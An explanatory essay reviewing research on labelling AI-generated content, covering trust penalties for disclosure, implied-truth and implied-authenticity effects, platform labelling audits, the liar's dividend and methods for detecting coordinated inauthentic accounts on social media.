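Readers may accept a message and still think less of its sender, as they did in the experiments by Schilke and Reimann that LeeYouk cites. Trust fell even when disclosure was compulsory. Since compulsory disclosure shows nothing about a person's honesty, the loss must come mainly from the AI use itself. In the invented feed, a voluntary label was mildly reassuring because honest people were more likely to add it. Real audiences don't seem to give people credit for disclosing AI use, or they give too little to offset the lost trust.

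The trust penalty for an AI label doesn't depend on anything in the writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Airbnb hosts seemed less trustworthy if a label said they had used an AI writing assistant, even though people had written all the profiles. In their own experiment, Joos and colleagues had two AI models rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, then showed the versions to 214 people without saying which was which. The rewriting had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent the posts seemed. Participants identified the rewritten posts only 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and tended to assume a human author when they were unsure.

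One prompt asked the AI to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy and more transparent, even though the author had never had the idea and nobody had checked it.

Unlabelled AI writing can also make its user look better. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, and could then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their view. Most left the AI version unchanged. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions were rated 23 points more informative and nearly 10 points clearer. The odds that readers placed the writer in a higher category of education were about five times as great for the AI versions.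 In a follow-up, different readers also trusted the AI-assisted writers more.

This makes the disclosure penalty look less like plain prejudice. Without a label, readers credit the writer for polish that came from a machine, so some loss of admiration when they learn the truth is only a correction. None of these studies compares the size of the undeserved credit with the size of the penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the penalty is correction. The correction applies to judgements of a person's skill, and gives no reason to think that their facts are wrong or that they meant to mislead anyone.

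### Sign-ups for a newsletter

In an online experiment reported in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. The picture was either the original agency photograph or a close copy made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a line underneath naming its source. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, though the researchers never sent one. Asking for a newsletter is closer to a decision than giving a rating, which has no consequences for the participant.

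In each group, between 36.5% and 39.3% asked for it. Neither the AI picture nor the label made a significant difference, though the experiment was too small to detect a change of less than about five percentage points.

One reason is that many people hadn't taken in the label. Only 51.6% of those whose picture had the words "AI-generated image" beneath it later said that AI had made it, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the same picture without the label and 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit. A label that changes so few people's minds about a picture's origin can't change many about anything else. The experiments in which labels did affect belief mostly showed people one post or headline at a time and asked about it immediately, which makes a label easier to take in than it would be in a moving feed.

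People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the site lower, even if they had seen the real photograph. The belief may not have caused the whole gap, because it wasn't randomly assigned. People who already distrust the news may be quicker both to suspect AI and to turn down a newsletter. Adena and colleagues tried to get around this by isolating the extra belief the label had created. In that analysis, thinking the picture was AI-made lowered people's opinion of the site, but the effect on sign-ups was too uncertain to establish.

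One participant who read the label under the picture assumed that the whole article was AI-generated too. Altay and Gilardi's readers similarly assumed that content made with some AI was made entirely by AI.

### Labels that explain how and why

If a bare label leads people to imagine the most extreme kind of AI use, a more detailed label might prevent this. The definitions in Altay and Gilardi's experiment did, but researchers supplied them at the start of a survey, and participants had to read them. A platform would have to get the same details from whoever uploads the post.

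LeeYouk built a prototype of such a system, called Unspectacular Feed, and tested it in 2026 with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators recorded which AI technique they had used, and could also explain why they used it, attach the source image and mark the altered area. Viewers could open this record under each post, blur the altered parts, and see how often the creator had disclosed AI use in the past.

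Viewers liked the disclosures more than they trusted the pictures. In 26 of 135 ratings on a five-point scale, they were comfortable with the disclosure but didn't trust the image. A generated picture of a world leader averaged 3.5 for comfort with its disclosure and 1.7 for trust, while an AI-enhanced photograph of a gravesite averaged 3.9 for comfort and 3.5 for trust. The scores should differ this way if viewers were using the details in the disclosures, because a picture of something that never happened deserves less trust than a touched-up photograph. But the pictures differed in many other ways, and no group saw them with a plain AI label, so the study can't show that the extra detail made the difference.

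The results for creators were less encouraging. All 15 uploaded the same fully generated picture of an airstrike. Nine correctly described it as a simulated scene, two as an extension of a scene and two as a visual enhancement. One chose a category meant for public figures, and one chose "audio cleanup" for a still image. None of them had a reason to lie, since this was a study and the researchers had told them how the picture was made. Detailed labels would need categories that people understand in the same way, and perhaps someone to check the answers.

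Detailed disclosures can also lower readers' trust. LeeYouk cites a study by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to a generated news image when told it was used to protect someone's privacy than when told it was used to save money. Even so, generated images lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. LeeYouk also cites research in which readers said they preferred detailed AI disclosures in the news. These readers checked sources more often, but they also reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe. The increase in source checking is promising because it is one of the few signs in this research that a label made people examine a claim instead of just trusting it less.

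### Information that people ask for

Someone could accept all of this and still favour labels on the grounds that people want to know whether a machine made what they are looking at. On this view, a label doesn't have to improve anyone's judgement about truth, and people can decide for themselves what to do with the information. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, concludes that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content.

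A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's American participants wanted labels on AI-generated content, and most weren't confident that they could tell human writing from AI writing by themselves. Most also anticipated the labels' effect, with 62% expecting to find labelled headlines less true, so it is hard to call them victims of it.

Readers may care whether AI made something for reasons unrelated to deception. Some don't want to spend longer reading a text than anyone spent writing it. Others want their clicks to go to human illustrators, or want to know how much of an impressive paragraph is the writer's own. These reasons would hold even if AI origin did not make deception any more or less likely, and they are the best argument for labeling how content was made. But such labels harm people who make true and honest things with AI, because readers believe their work slightly less. Whether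 that is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to readers' curiosity.

The argument depends on labels informing people about origin, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said that an AI label helped them understand how an image was made more than a "false" label did, but this measured their opinion of the label rather than what they had learned. Adena and colleagues' experiment did test what people learned, and nearly half of those who saw the label got the origin wrong. A label can also mislead people about origin, as when a photographer removes a speck of dust and viewers conclude from the label that AI made the whole picture. Altay and Gilardi's participants favoured labels most strongly when AI had written an entire article, but a single phrase can't distinguish that from smaller uses. People who defend labels as information therefore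 have good reason to want them more specific, or reserved for content that is mostly machine-made.

Many people also want AI labels to keep them from being deceived, which knowing an image's origin can't ensure. The 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups doubted that platforms would label reliably, but they thought labels would help them spot AI images and avoid being deceived. A correct label does help people spot AI images, but it doesn't protect them from a real photograph with a false caption.

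## What does a label on some content do to the rest?

Platforms label only some of the machine-made content they carry. A reader who scrolls past a bakery's labelled advert may assume that the unlabelled flood photograph below it has passed some kind of check. If many people reason like this, AI labels could make unlabelled deceptive posts more convincing.

### How many AI-made posts get a label

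In 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to see how many would be labelled. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

In 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten generators, though not every platform could take every file.

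| Platform | Indicator, 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram may have improved a great deal between the two tests, but the tests used different generators, and Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the result. With only 17 files, one or two different outcomes would change the percentages noticeably.

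These uploads were easy cases, because 15 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made carried a standard AI marker that free tools could detect, and nobody had tried to remove it. The platforms remove most of these markers during uploading, so a file that someone downloads and posts elsewhere often lacks them. When the researchers searched for topics such as war and floods, they found that each platform had labelled or otherwise disclosed only 20% to 50% of the AI-made content. The rates were much higher for posts found through terms such as "madewithai", whose makers were open about using AI.

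Some labels are also easy to miss. Only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's appeared directly on the post. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away, so those posts looked unlabelled to someone scrolling past.

### What a missing label is worth

It is reasonable to trust an unlabelled picture slightly more if the labels are accurate. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and that the platform labels 100 of those and no real photographs. Of the 1,100 unlabelled pictures, 200 are AI-made, or about 18%, compared with 25% of the whole feed. If the platform labelled 270 of the 300 instead, only 30 of the 930 unlabelled pictures would be AI-made, or about 3%.

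Readers trust a missing label too much if they overestimate how many AI-made pictures the platform catches. They can also go wrong by treating a missing label as evidence that the caption is true. A reader who infers from the missing label that the flood photograph came from a camera is right, but the flood happened in another country six years ago.

A missing label isn't evidence of honesty if labels depend on people declaring their AI use. In the invented feed, honest users declared AI more often than deceivers, so unlabelled posts were slightly more likely than average to be deceptive. On real platforms, the mix of self-declared and platform-added labels is changing. Uploaders had added about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had added most of the others.

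### The implied truth effect

Psychologists studied this problem with fact-checks before they studied it with AI. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began marking some false news stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, pointed out that a story without the warning might have passed a fact-check or might never have been checked. Readers who assumed it had passed would trust it too much.

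They modelled a reader who starts with some belief about how likely a headline is to be true, how often fact-checkers examine headlines, and how often they make mistakes. For example, suppose the reader gives a headline an even chance of being true and thinks that fact-checkers examine 10% of headlines and never make mistakes. All the true headlines and 90% of the false ones will then have no warning, so the chance that a headline without one is true will be 50 ÷ (50 + 45), or 53%. If the reader thinks that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, the chance is 50 ÷ (50 + 25), or 67%. So the more headlines a reader thinks are checked, the more they trust those without a warning.

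In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate 24 headlines, half of them true. One group saw a warning on six of the twelve false headlines, and the other saw no warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 0.032, while headlines shown without it in the same group gained about 0.011, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026).

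Each unmarked false headline gained only a third as much belief as each marked one lost, but fact-checkers reach only a small part of what people read. On these figures, warnings would raise total belief in false headlines if fact-checkers marked fewer than about a quarter of them. This assumes the gain stays the same however few warnings people see. It would probably shrink, since people who rarely see a warning have less reason to think anyone is checking.

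Pennycook and colleagues tested a remedy in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing and used a much more noticeable warning, "FALSE". People were again more willing to share false headlines without a warning. But when some of the true headlines were also tagged "TRUE", the effect disappeared and reversed slightly. Many of the people who saw only warnings thought fact-checkers had verified the other headlines. Far fewer thought so when they also saw "TRUE" tags.

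Platforms could try something similar with AI. YouTube already shows the words "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if C2PA metadata confirms it, and Instagram now has a similar label, as Lacsina reported. But the "TRUE" tag applied to the headline's claim, while the camera label applies only to the file. The flood photograph could get that label and become more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues welcome YouTube's notice, but they also cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of a provenance record with that of the picture it described.

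### The same effect with AI images

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* warned of an "implied un-manipulated effect", in which people assume that media without a label is unaltered. Researchers now usually call it the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it in April 2025 by showing 877 German Instagram users twelve mock Instagram posts each. Six had news photographs of real events, and six had AI-made or AI-altered images that fact-checkers had already exposed. One group saw no labels. The others saw three of the six AI images labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Everyone then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

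Both labels lowered that rating by a similar amount, 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "Misleading". The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the smaller text under both labels said that the post contained media generated with AI.

Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the drop for labelled ones. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 52nd. On the 0-to-1 scale, belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The rise for the AI images was small enough to be chance, and so was the difference between the two rises. The experiment is decent evidence that labels make people trust real photographs slightly more, and weak evidence that they help unlabelled fakes.

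More trust in real photographs is an improvement if people are too suspicious to begin with, and they often are. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. But in the German experiment the extra trust was always deserved, because each unlabelled real photograph showed an event that had happened. Unlike the flood post, none of the posts used a real photograph to make a false claim, so the experiment can't show whether labels make such posts more believable.

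For AI-made fakes alone, partial labelling still seems better than none. On the German figures, it lowers belief in each labelled fake by about 0.09 on the scale and raises belief in each unlabelled one by 0.01 to 0.02. If a third of 100 fakes were labelled, total belief would fall by roughly 3 points for the labelled fakes and rise by about 1 for the rest, a net fall of about 2.

Other experiments give mixed results. In the largest, described in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, 11,044 people across two surveys judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. But Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they labelled headlines. The medium may explain the difference, since people don't usually treat a headline as a recording that could be genuine or fake.

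Experiments by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong in *It Works When It Works* suggest a possible reason for these differences. Seeing labelled AI images had almost no overall effect on whether people thought that later, unlabelled AI images were human-made, but the analysis suggests that two effects had cancelled out. The labels implied that an image without one was authentic, and they also made people more suspicious of images in general. Labels could therefore make unlabelled images seem more authentic on one platform and less authentic on another. This presumably depends on how many labels people see and how much they trust the platform to apply them, but none of these experiments varied the number of labels.

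### False claims with real photographs

Höltervennhoff and colleagues did include posts like the flood photograph. In April 2025, their participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, each judged 24 news posts, six for every pairing of a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image. One group saw no labels, one saw labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were missing from a third of the AI images and wrongly placed on a third of the human-made ones.

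The benefit was small. People correctly rejected about 85% of the false claims with labeled AI images and 82% of those with unlabeled ones. The labels also made people doubt true claims with AI images and accept more of the false claims with human-made images, but didn't change belief in true claims with human-made images. So the implied truth effect increased belief only in false claims, the opposite of what the German experiment suggested.

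With labels, people were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that is 0 for someone who can't tell the two apart and rises as they get better at it. It fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. At the participants' average level of caution, this means accepting about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the evidence that labels did harm is weak, but there is no sign that they helped people judge the posts as a whole.

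There are two plausible reasons why the labels increased belief in false claims with real photographs. People may have thought that the platform would mark anything false, as Pennycook's participants did. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI, so that they thought less about older tricks such as false captions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they call for different remedies. Explaining the label clearly might correct the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't necessarily make people think about the older tricks again.

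The participants didn't fully trust the labelling, either. Among those who saw correct labels on every AI image, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there weren't any. The question may have prompted this answer by asking whether some labels were missing. People can also say a labelling system is unreliable and still rely on it when they judge a post.

How much the spillover matters depends on how many misleading posts are AI-made. Of the notes that Chrysidis and colleagues collected on misleading videos on X, about 13% were about AI-made content. If 13 of every 100 misleading videos were AI-made and the platform labelled a third of those, about four would have labels. If the German figures applied, belief in each labelled video would fall by 0.09 on the scale, or about 0.4 in total. Belief in each of the other 96 would rise by 0.02, or about 1.8 in total. Labels would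 then increase total belief in misleading videos, unless the real gain for each unlabelled video was less than about a fifth of the German one.

That may well be the case, because a quarter of the posts Pawelczyk's participants saw had a label, and labels on X are much rarer. True videos without a label would also gain credibility, so people might not become worse at telling true from false. But the example shows why testing labels only on AI-made fakes makes them look more useful than they would be in a feed where most misleading content comes from cameras.

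### Suspicion in a mixed crowd

The content around a labelled post may also affect how much the label reduces trust in it. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and told them that either a person or an AI had written the text. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, believing that AI had written a profile reduced trust in it only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner* that pass for human.

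One explanation is that people use AI origin to compare hosts. In a mixed set, a host whose profile seems AI-written looks lazier or less sincere than one who apparently took the trouble to write, but if every host uses AI, nobody stands out. AI origin works the same way as a sign of deception, though readers of host profiles are judging effort and sincerity as well as honesty, and they may be wrong about what AI use shows about any of these.

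If the effect holds outside Airbnb, trust in AI-assisted work could be lowest while AI use is common but not universal, as it now is on much of the web, and recover as nearly everyone adopts it. But a 2019 result from one kind of text is weak evidence for a forecast, and readers who learn that every profile is machine-written may care less about the label but also give profiles less attention.

Suspicion can spread without labels. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in early 2026. A language model flagged 38 (4.4%) as accusing the book of being AI-written, though two of those made no such claim. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

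Some of this suspicion is probably right. Self-published books drew more of it than those from established publishers, and several reviewers of gardening books pointed out generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. But only seven of the 36 reviews that made an accusation relied mainly on such evidence. Another seven gave no evidence, and most of the rest cited the prose, shallow content or mistakes, which human authors can also produce.

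Two reviewers suspected that books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT appeared, were machine-written. They seem to use "AI" to mean dull or repetitive writing. One would expect this mistake when readers know that some books are machine-written but can't tell which, because a tedious book can then look like a fraud.

The study can't show that the mixture caused the suspicion, because it covers a single moment and generative AI books may actually contain more AI text. The accusations didn't seem to hurt the books much, either. Those with at least one flagged review had about the same sales rank as the others, and *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, which drew the most accusations, still averaged 4.1 stars. Critical reviews come from the least satisfied readers, so the 4.4% figure is a poor guide to how many ordinary buyers have doubts.

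### Does the discount wear off?

If AI-made content becomes unremarkable, people may stop marking it down. The closest studies compare people with different amounts of experience with AI, and their results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that British readers penalised a labelled article less if they had been introduced to generative AI before seeing the label. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels on political messages had no significant effect, whatever people's previous experience with AI. Since the labels produced no penalty, that result can't show that experience removes one. Pawelczyk and colleagues recorded participants' AI use and skills, and found no reliable difference between subgroups in the effect of the labels.

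Even a clear gap between heavy and light users wouldn't prove that familiarity reduces the penalty. People who like AI use it more, so their milder reaction to the label might have come before their experience with it. The average user in 2030 also may not resemble today's enthusiasts.

Comparing older experiments with newer ones doesn't settle the matter either. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (margin of error 0.03 to 0.24) in Wittenberg and colleagues' first American experiment in 2023, and by 0.27 (0.13 to 0.42) in the German one in 2025. The margins of error overlap, and the experiments differed in design. The German participants also saw real photographs, read a sentence explaining the label, and judged whether an event had happened rather than whether a post's claim was true. The difference could therefore come from the country, the design, the year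 or chance. Repeating the same survey every year with new participants would at least hold the questions constant.

The effect of a label can also fade in more than one way. People might still see the label but no longer think less of the post, and it would then work as the neutral note its designers intended. Or they might stop noticing it, which research on computer security warnings suggests can happen quickly. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment by Anderson and colleagues, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention for longer.

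People seem likely to start ignoring AI labels too, since the labels look alike and appear mostly on harmless posts. People do notice them in a laboratory. When Mitrevska and colleagues tracked the eyes and brain activity of 30 people looking at faces, a label triggered an early brain response, and people looked at labelled faces more often but more briefly. But these participants saw one face at a time and knew they were in an experiment. In Adena and colleagues' newsletter experiment, nearly half the people who saw the label didn't conclude that the picture was AI-made, and people scrolling quickly through a feed are likely to miss labels more often.

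A better experiment would vary the AI share of the feed. Participants would scroll through simulated feeds in which 10%, 50% or 90% of posts were AI-made. The platform would label none, a third or all of the AI-made posts in each feed. Each feed would pair both true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. The share of false claims would be the same for AI-made and human-made posts, so believing a post less because it was AI-made would be a mistake. The researchers would measure belief in each kind of post and use it to calculate discernment.

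The competing explanations predict different results. If the discount comes from comparing AI-made posts with human ones, it should be largest in a mixed feed and shrink as the AI share approaches 100%. If people simply get used to labels, the discount should depend on how many labels they have seen, regardless of the AI share. A separate set of feeds, with more falsehoods among the AI-made posts, would show whether people notice when the label does help predict accuracy. Participants would have to come back over several weeks, since a ten-minute survey can't show a habit forming.

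Such an experiment would also need roughly 8,000 people per feed to find out whether the spillover in one feed was half as big as in another, judging by the precision that Pawelczyk and colleagues achieved with 877 people. Showing each person more posts would reduce that number somewhat.

### Calling real evidence fake

General suspicion can also help someone who has been caught. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend."

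How much we should believe a politician who calls a damaging recording fake depends on how many such recordings are fake. Suppose that 100 damaging recordings of politicians come out and two are fake. The victims of the fakes always deny them, and half of the politicians in the 98 real ones also say theirs are fake. Two of the 51 denials are then true, or 4%. If 20 of the 100 recordings are fake, 20 of the 60 denials are true, or 33%. With more fakes around, a politician who lies about a genuine recording gains a good deal of reasonable doubt without producing any evidence.

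Honest uses of AI, such as labelled adverts, don't make it any likelier that someone forged a politician's voice, however common they are. Doubt about a recording of a politician should grow only with the share of forgeries among recordings of that kind. But if a feed full of AI pictures makes people suspicious of everything, as Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong's results suggest it partly does, a liar can benefit from AI content that deceives nobody.

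In this setting, implied authenticity is useful, provided that labelling is reliable. If a platform labelled 18 of the 20 fakes and no real recordings, only two of the 42 denied recordings without a label would be fake, or about 5%. A viewer could then reasonably answer the politician by pointing to the missing label. If the platform labelled only a third of the fakes, the share Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on sensitive topics, about 25% of the denied recordings without a label would still be fake, and the missing label would do little to weaken the excuse. Labelling more of the fakes therefore weakens the liar's excuse and makes people's trust in unlabelled content better founded.

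A label wrongly attached to real content has the opposite effect, because the platform then appears to support anyone who falsely calls that content fake. People in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups worried that mistaken labels on historical photographs could make others doubt the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the survey, though, 34% of participants thought it was worse to leave an AI image unlabelled, 17% thought it was worse to label a real one as AI-made, and 48% thought the two mistakes equally bad. A few people in the groups argued that real pictures are easier to authenticate, since other pictures of the same event usually exist. That is true of a flooded high street, but a secret recording of a conversation may be the only one.

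In the early 2020s, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians can win back support by dismissing reports of a scandal as misinformation. The tactic won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but largely not when they had seen it on video. Most people at the time had not yet seen a fake video they couldn't recognise, so video may now give less protection against this tactic.

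## How is coordinated inauthenticity found, and does AI hide it?

AI labels and provenance records describe a file, but investigators who look for organised deception on social media mostly study accounts. They search for groups of accounts that work together while hiding their connection or who runs them. Facebook began calling this coordinated inauthentic behaviour in 2018. A fake crowd is deceptive whether a person or a chatbot writes its posts, so other people's honest use of AI doesn't make it less suspicious. But honest people also act together online, and AI can make a fake crowd harder to tell from a real one.

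### Judging accounts instead of posts

On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts. Facebook (2018) said it didn't want people building networks of accounts that misled others about who they were or what they were doing. One of the Pages, "Resisters", hid who was running it while organising a protest in Washington against a real far-right rally. Five legitimate Pages, unaware of this, had agreed to co-host the protest, and more than 600 people had said they would attend.

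A small mistake exposed the network. For seven minutes, "Resisters" had an administrator account that Facebook had already linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. Facebook still declined to name a culprit. Alex Stamos, its security chief, wrote that coincidences happen, that authentic political groups had also interacted with the agency's posts, and that someone else might be copying its methods. He added that Facebook could enforce its rules without knowing who had broken them.

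Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, explained that Facebook judges behaviour rather than content because most of what coordinated inauthentic campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from the people it seemed to come from. Facebook had removed more than 50 such networks in the previous year.

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divided online deception into those three parts. François observed that Americans worried mostly about actors, such as Russian trolls, while technology companies concentrated on behaviour and governments on content. Content attracts lawmakers because everyone can see a post, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether fifty accounts have one owner. AI labels also concern content. In one of her examples, Facebook removed a network of 200 pages, groups and accounts in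 the Philippines in March 2019. The network's posts included doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook removed it because the people behind it had coordinated through fake accounts.

### What counts as inauthentic

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now defines coordinated inauthentic behavior as sophisticated deception by a network under common control, in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators try to escape detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required the operators to be mainly trying to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition.

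Coordinated inauthenticity doesn't depend on AI. Twenty branches of a bakery chain that post the same AI-generated rabbit on the same morning, under their own names, are coordinating openly. But if the owner of one bakery invents twenty customers who praise the buns, those customers are inauthentic even if the owner wrote every word without AI.

Thiele and colleagues (2025) argue that inauthenticity is the wrong test, according to Giglietto's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an overview of recent research. They say the term confuses deception with the intention to manipulate, which they see as the real problem, and that it fits badly on platforms where people normally use pseudonyms. They would rather talk of coordinated manipulation, and classify campaigns by scale, elaborateness and how much they disguise themselves.

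The objection is right about names, since a made-up name on Reddit doesn't show whether its owner is honest, and François pointed out that pseudonyms protect vulnerable people. But someone who posts the same view under twenty pseudonyms still misleads readers about how many people hold it. Common ownership is also easier to observe than intentions. Meta moved further from Thiele and colleagues' position when it dropped the condition about public debate, because its definition now relies more on false identity.

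The same overview describes a more political criticism by Hurcombe (2025), who argues that the term suits Meta because it lets the company blame outsiders and draws attention away from the platform's design and from genuine but fiercely partisan accounts.

### From shared habits to a network

Platforms can check which computers accounts connect from and who pays for their adverts. Outside researchers usually can't, so they look for accounts whose public behaviour is too similar to be independent. They first choose which behaviour to compare, such as the links accounts share, the minute they post, or the videos and phrases they reuse.

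They then measure how alike each pair of accounts is. Sharing something rare should count for more than sharing something common, and a standard weighting known as TF-IDF takes care of this:

weight = times the account used the item × log(all accounts ÷ accounts that used the item)

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 accounts, 500 have linked to a big news site, 100 to a cooking blog and 10 to the website of an obscure film. Account A links to the news site four times and to the film once. Account B links once to the film and once to the cooking blog, while account C links once to the news site and once to the cooking blog. Researchers compare these patterns using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for accounts with no links in common to 1 for accounts with the same pattern. On raw counts, A looks much more like C (0.69) than like B (0.17). When rarer links get more weight, A looks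 much more like B (0.77) than like C (0.15), because A and B both link to the film, which few people do by chance.

These scores form a network in which more similar accounts have stronger ties. Most ties are weak and mean nothing, so researchers cut those below a high threshold. They may also keep only the most central accounts, those with strong ties to other well-connected accounts. People then check the remaining clusters for other signs of common control, such as matching usernames, biographies or profile pictures.

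That final check matters because the cut-offs are often relative. A rule that keeps the most central 2% of accounts will select some even if nobody in the sample is coordinating.

### A test on 1.35 million TikTok videos

Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, applied this method to videos about the American presidential election that 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024. They built a separate network for each trace and each month.

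| Trace | What the network contained |
|---|---|
| Same hashtags in the same order | Clusters of 68 accounts in August, 68 others in September and 19 in October |
| Links to the same website in video descriptions | 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, all promoting one film |
| Posting within the same few minutes | Four clusters in August and two in September |
| Identical speech, posted at the same moment at least twice | 102 accounts in August and 42 in September |
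| Near-identical video, posted at the same moment at least twice | 67 accounts in August, which reappeared later |
| Duets and stitches, which combine a user's video with someone else's | Nothing suspicious; people were reacting to popular videos |
| Video replies to comments | Partisans arguing with opponents, with no shared timing or script |
| Links in comments | A sparse network, mostly links to other TikTok videos |
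| Similar wording in comments | People commenting on the same popular videos |

In the August hashtag cluster, several signs together pointed to coordination. All 68 usernames began with the same candidate's name. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and their videos carried the same watermark. One sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 video descriptions. Just over a third of the videos had synthetic voices, so a search for AI voices would have missed most of them. It would also have flagged many honest users' videos, because TikTok gives all its users a text-to-speech tool.

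AI was more central to the September speech cluster. Its 42 accounts posted identical audio, in a voice resembling a candidate's, at the same moment over different pictures. Luceri and colleagues compared 426 of these clips with 3,268 genuine recordings of the candidate and concluded that much of the audio was synthetic. They had already found the accounts through the repeated speech and its timing, which didn't require knowing that the audio was synthetic.

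Several clusters had little to do with persuading voters. One sold merchandise to both Republicans and Democrats. Another copied the name and profile picture of a popular stock-market account, and a third posted appeals for families in Gaza that led to various PayPal links. Each trace turned up a largely different set of accounts, even within a single campaign, so a researcher who used only one trace would have missed most of the network.

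It is less certain how many of these accounts were inauthentic. Two people inspected the clusters independently and nearly always agreed, and every account in some clusters has since disappeared from TikTok. But many other accounts stayed active, and both people could have made the same mistake. The method measures coordination, and people must then judge whether inauthenticity explains it. An account named after a candidate is open about its politics, so it deceives people only if one operator is posing as many supporters. Sixty-eight volunteers reposting material from a shared folder could leave some of the same traces.

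### Honest crowds coordinate too

Fan clubs agree on a time to push a song up the charts, and activists hand out hashtags and sample messages before a protest. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes telling an orchestrated campaign from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd as a persistent challenge. Giglietto's overview cites research on the 2022 protests in China against Covid restrictions, where coordinated activity was used both to mobilise protesters and to repress them.

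Coordination has its own base-rate problem. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to deceptive networks, and that a method catches half of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 100, higher than the peak ratio for AI tracks on Deezer. Yet the method flags 500 deceptive accounts and 495 honest ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts are honest. If a protest leads more honest accounts to coordinate and the method flags 5% of all honest accounts, the ratio falls to 10 and only about one flagged account in eleven is deceptive. Honest coordination therefore makes coordination weaker evidence of deception, just as honest AI use does for AI origin.

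Few studies measure how often detection methods wrongly flag honest groups. Luceri and colleagues compared one network's posting times with those of ordinary accounts but had no comparison group of known fan clubs or campaign volunteers. They chose strict thresholds to limit false positives and warned that others could use such methods to suppress dissent.

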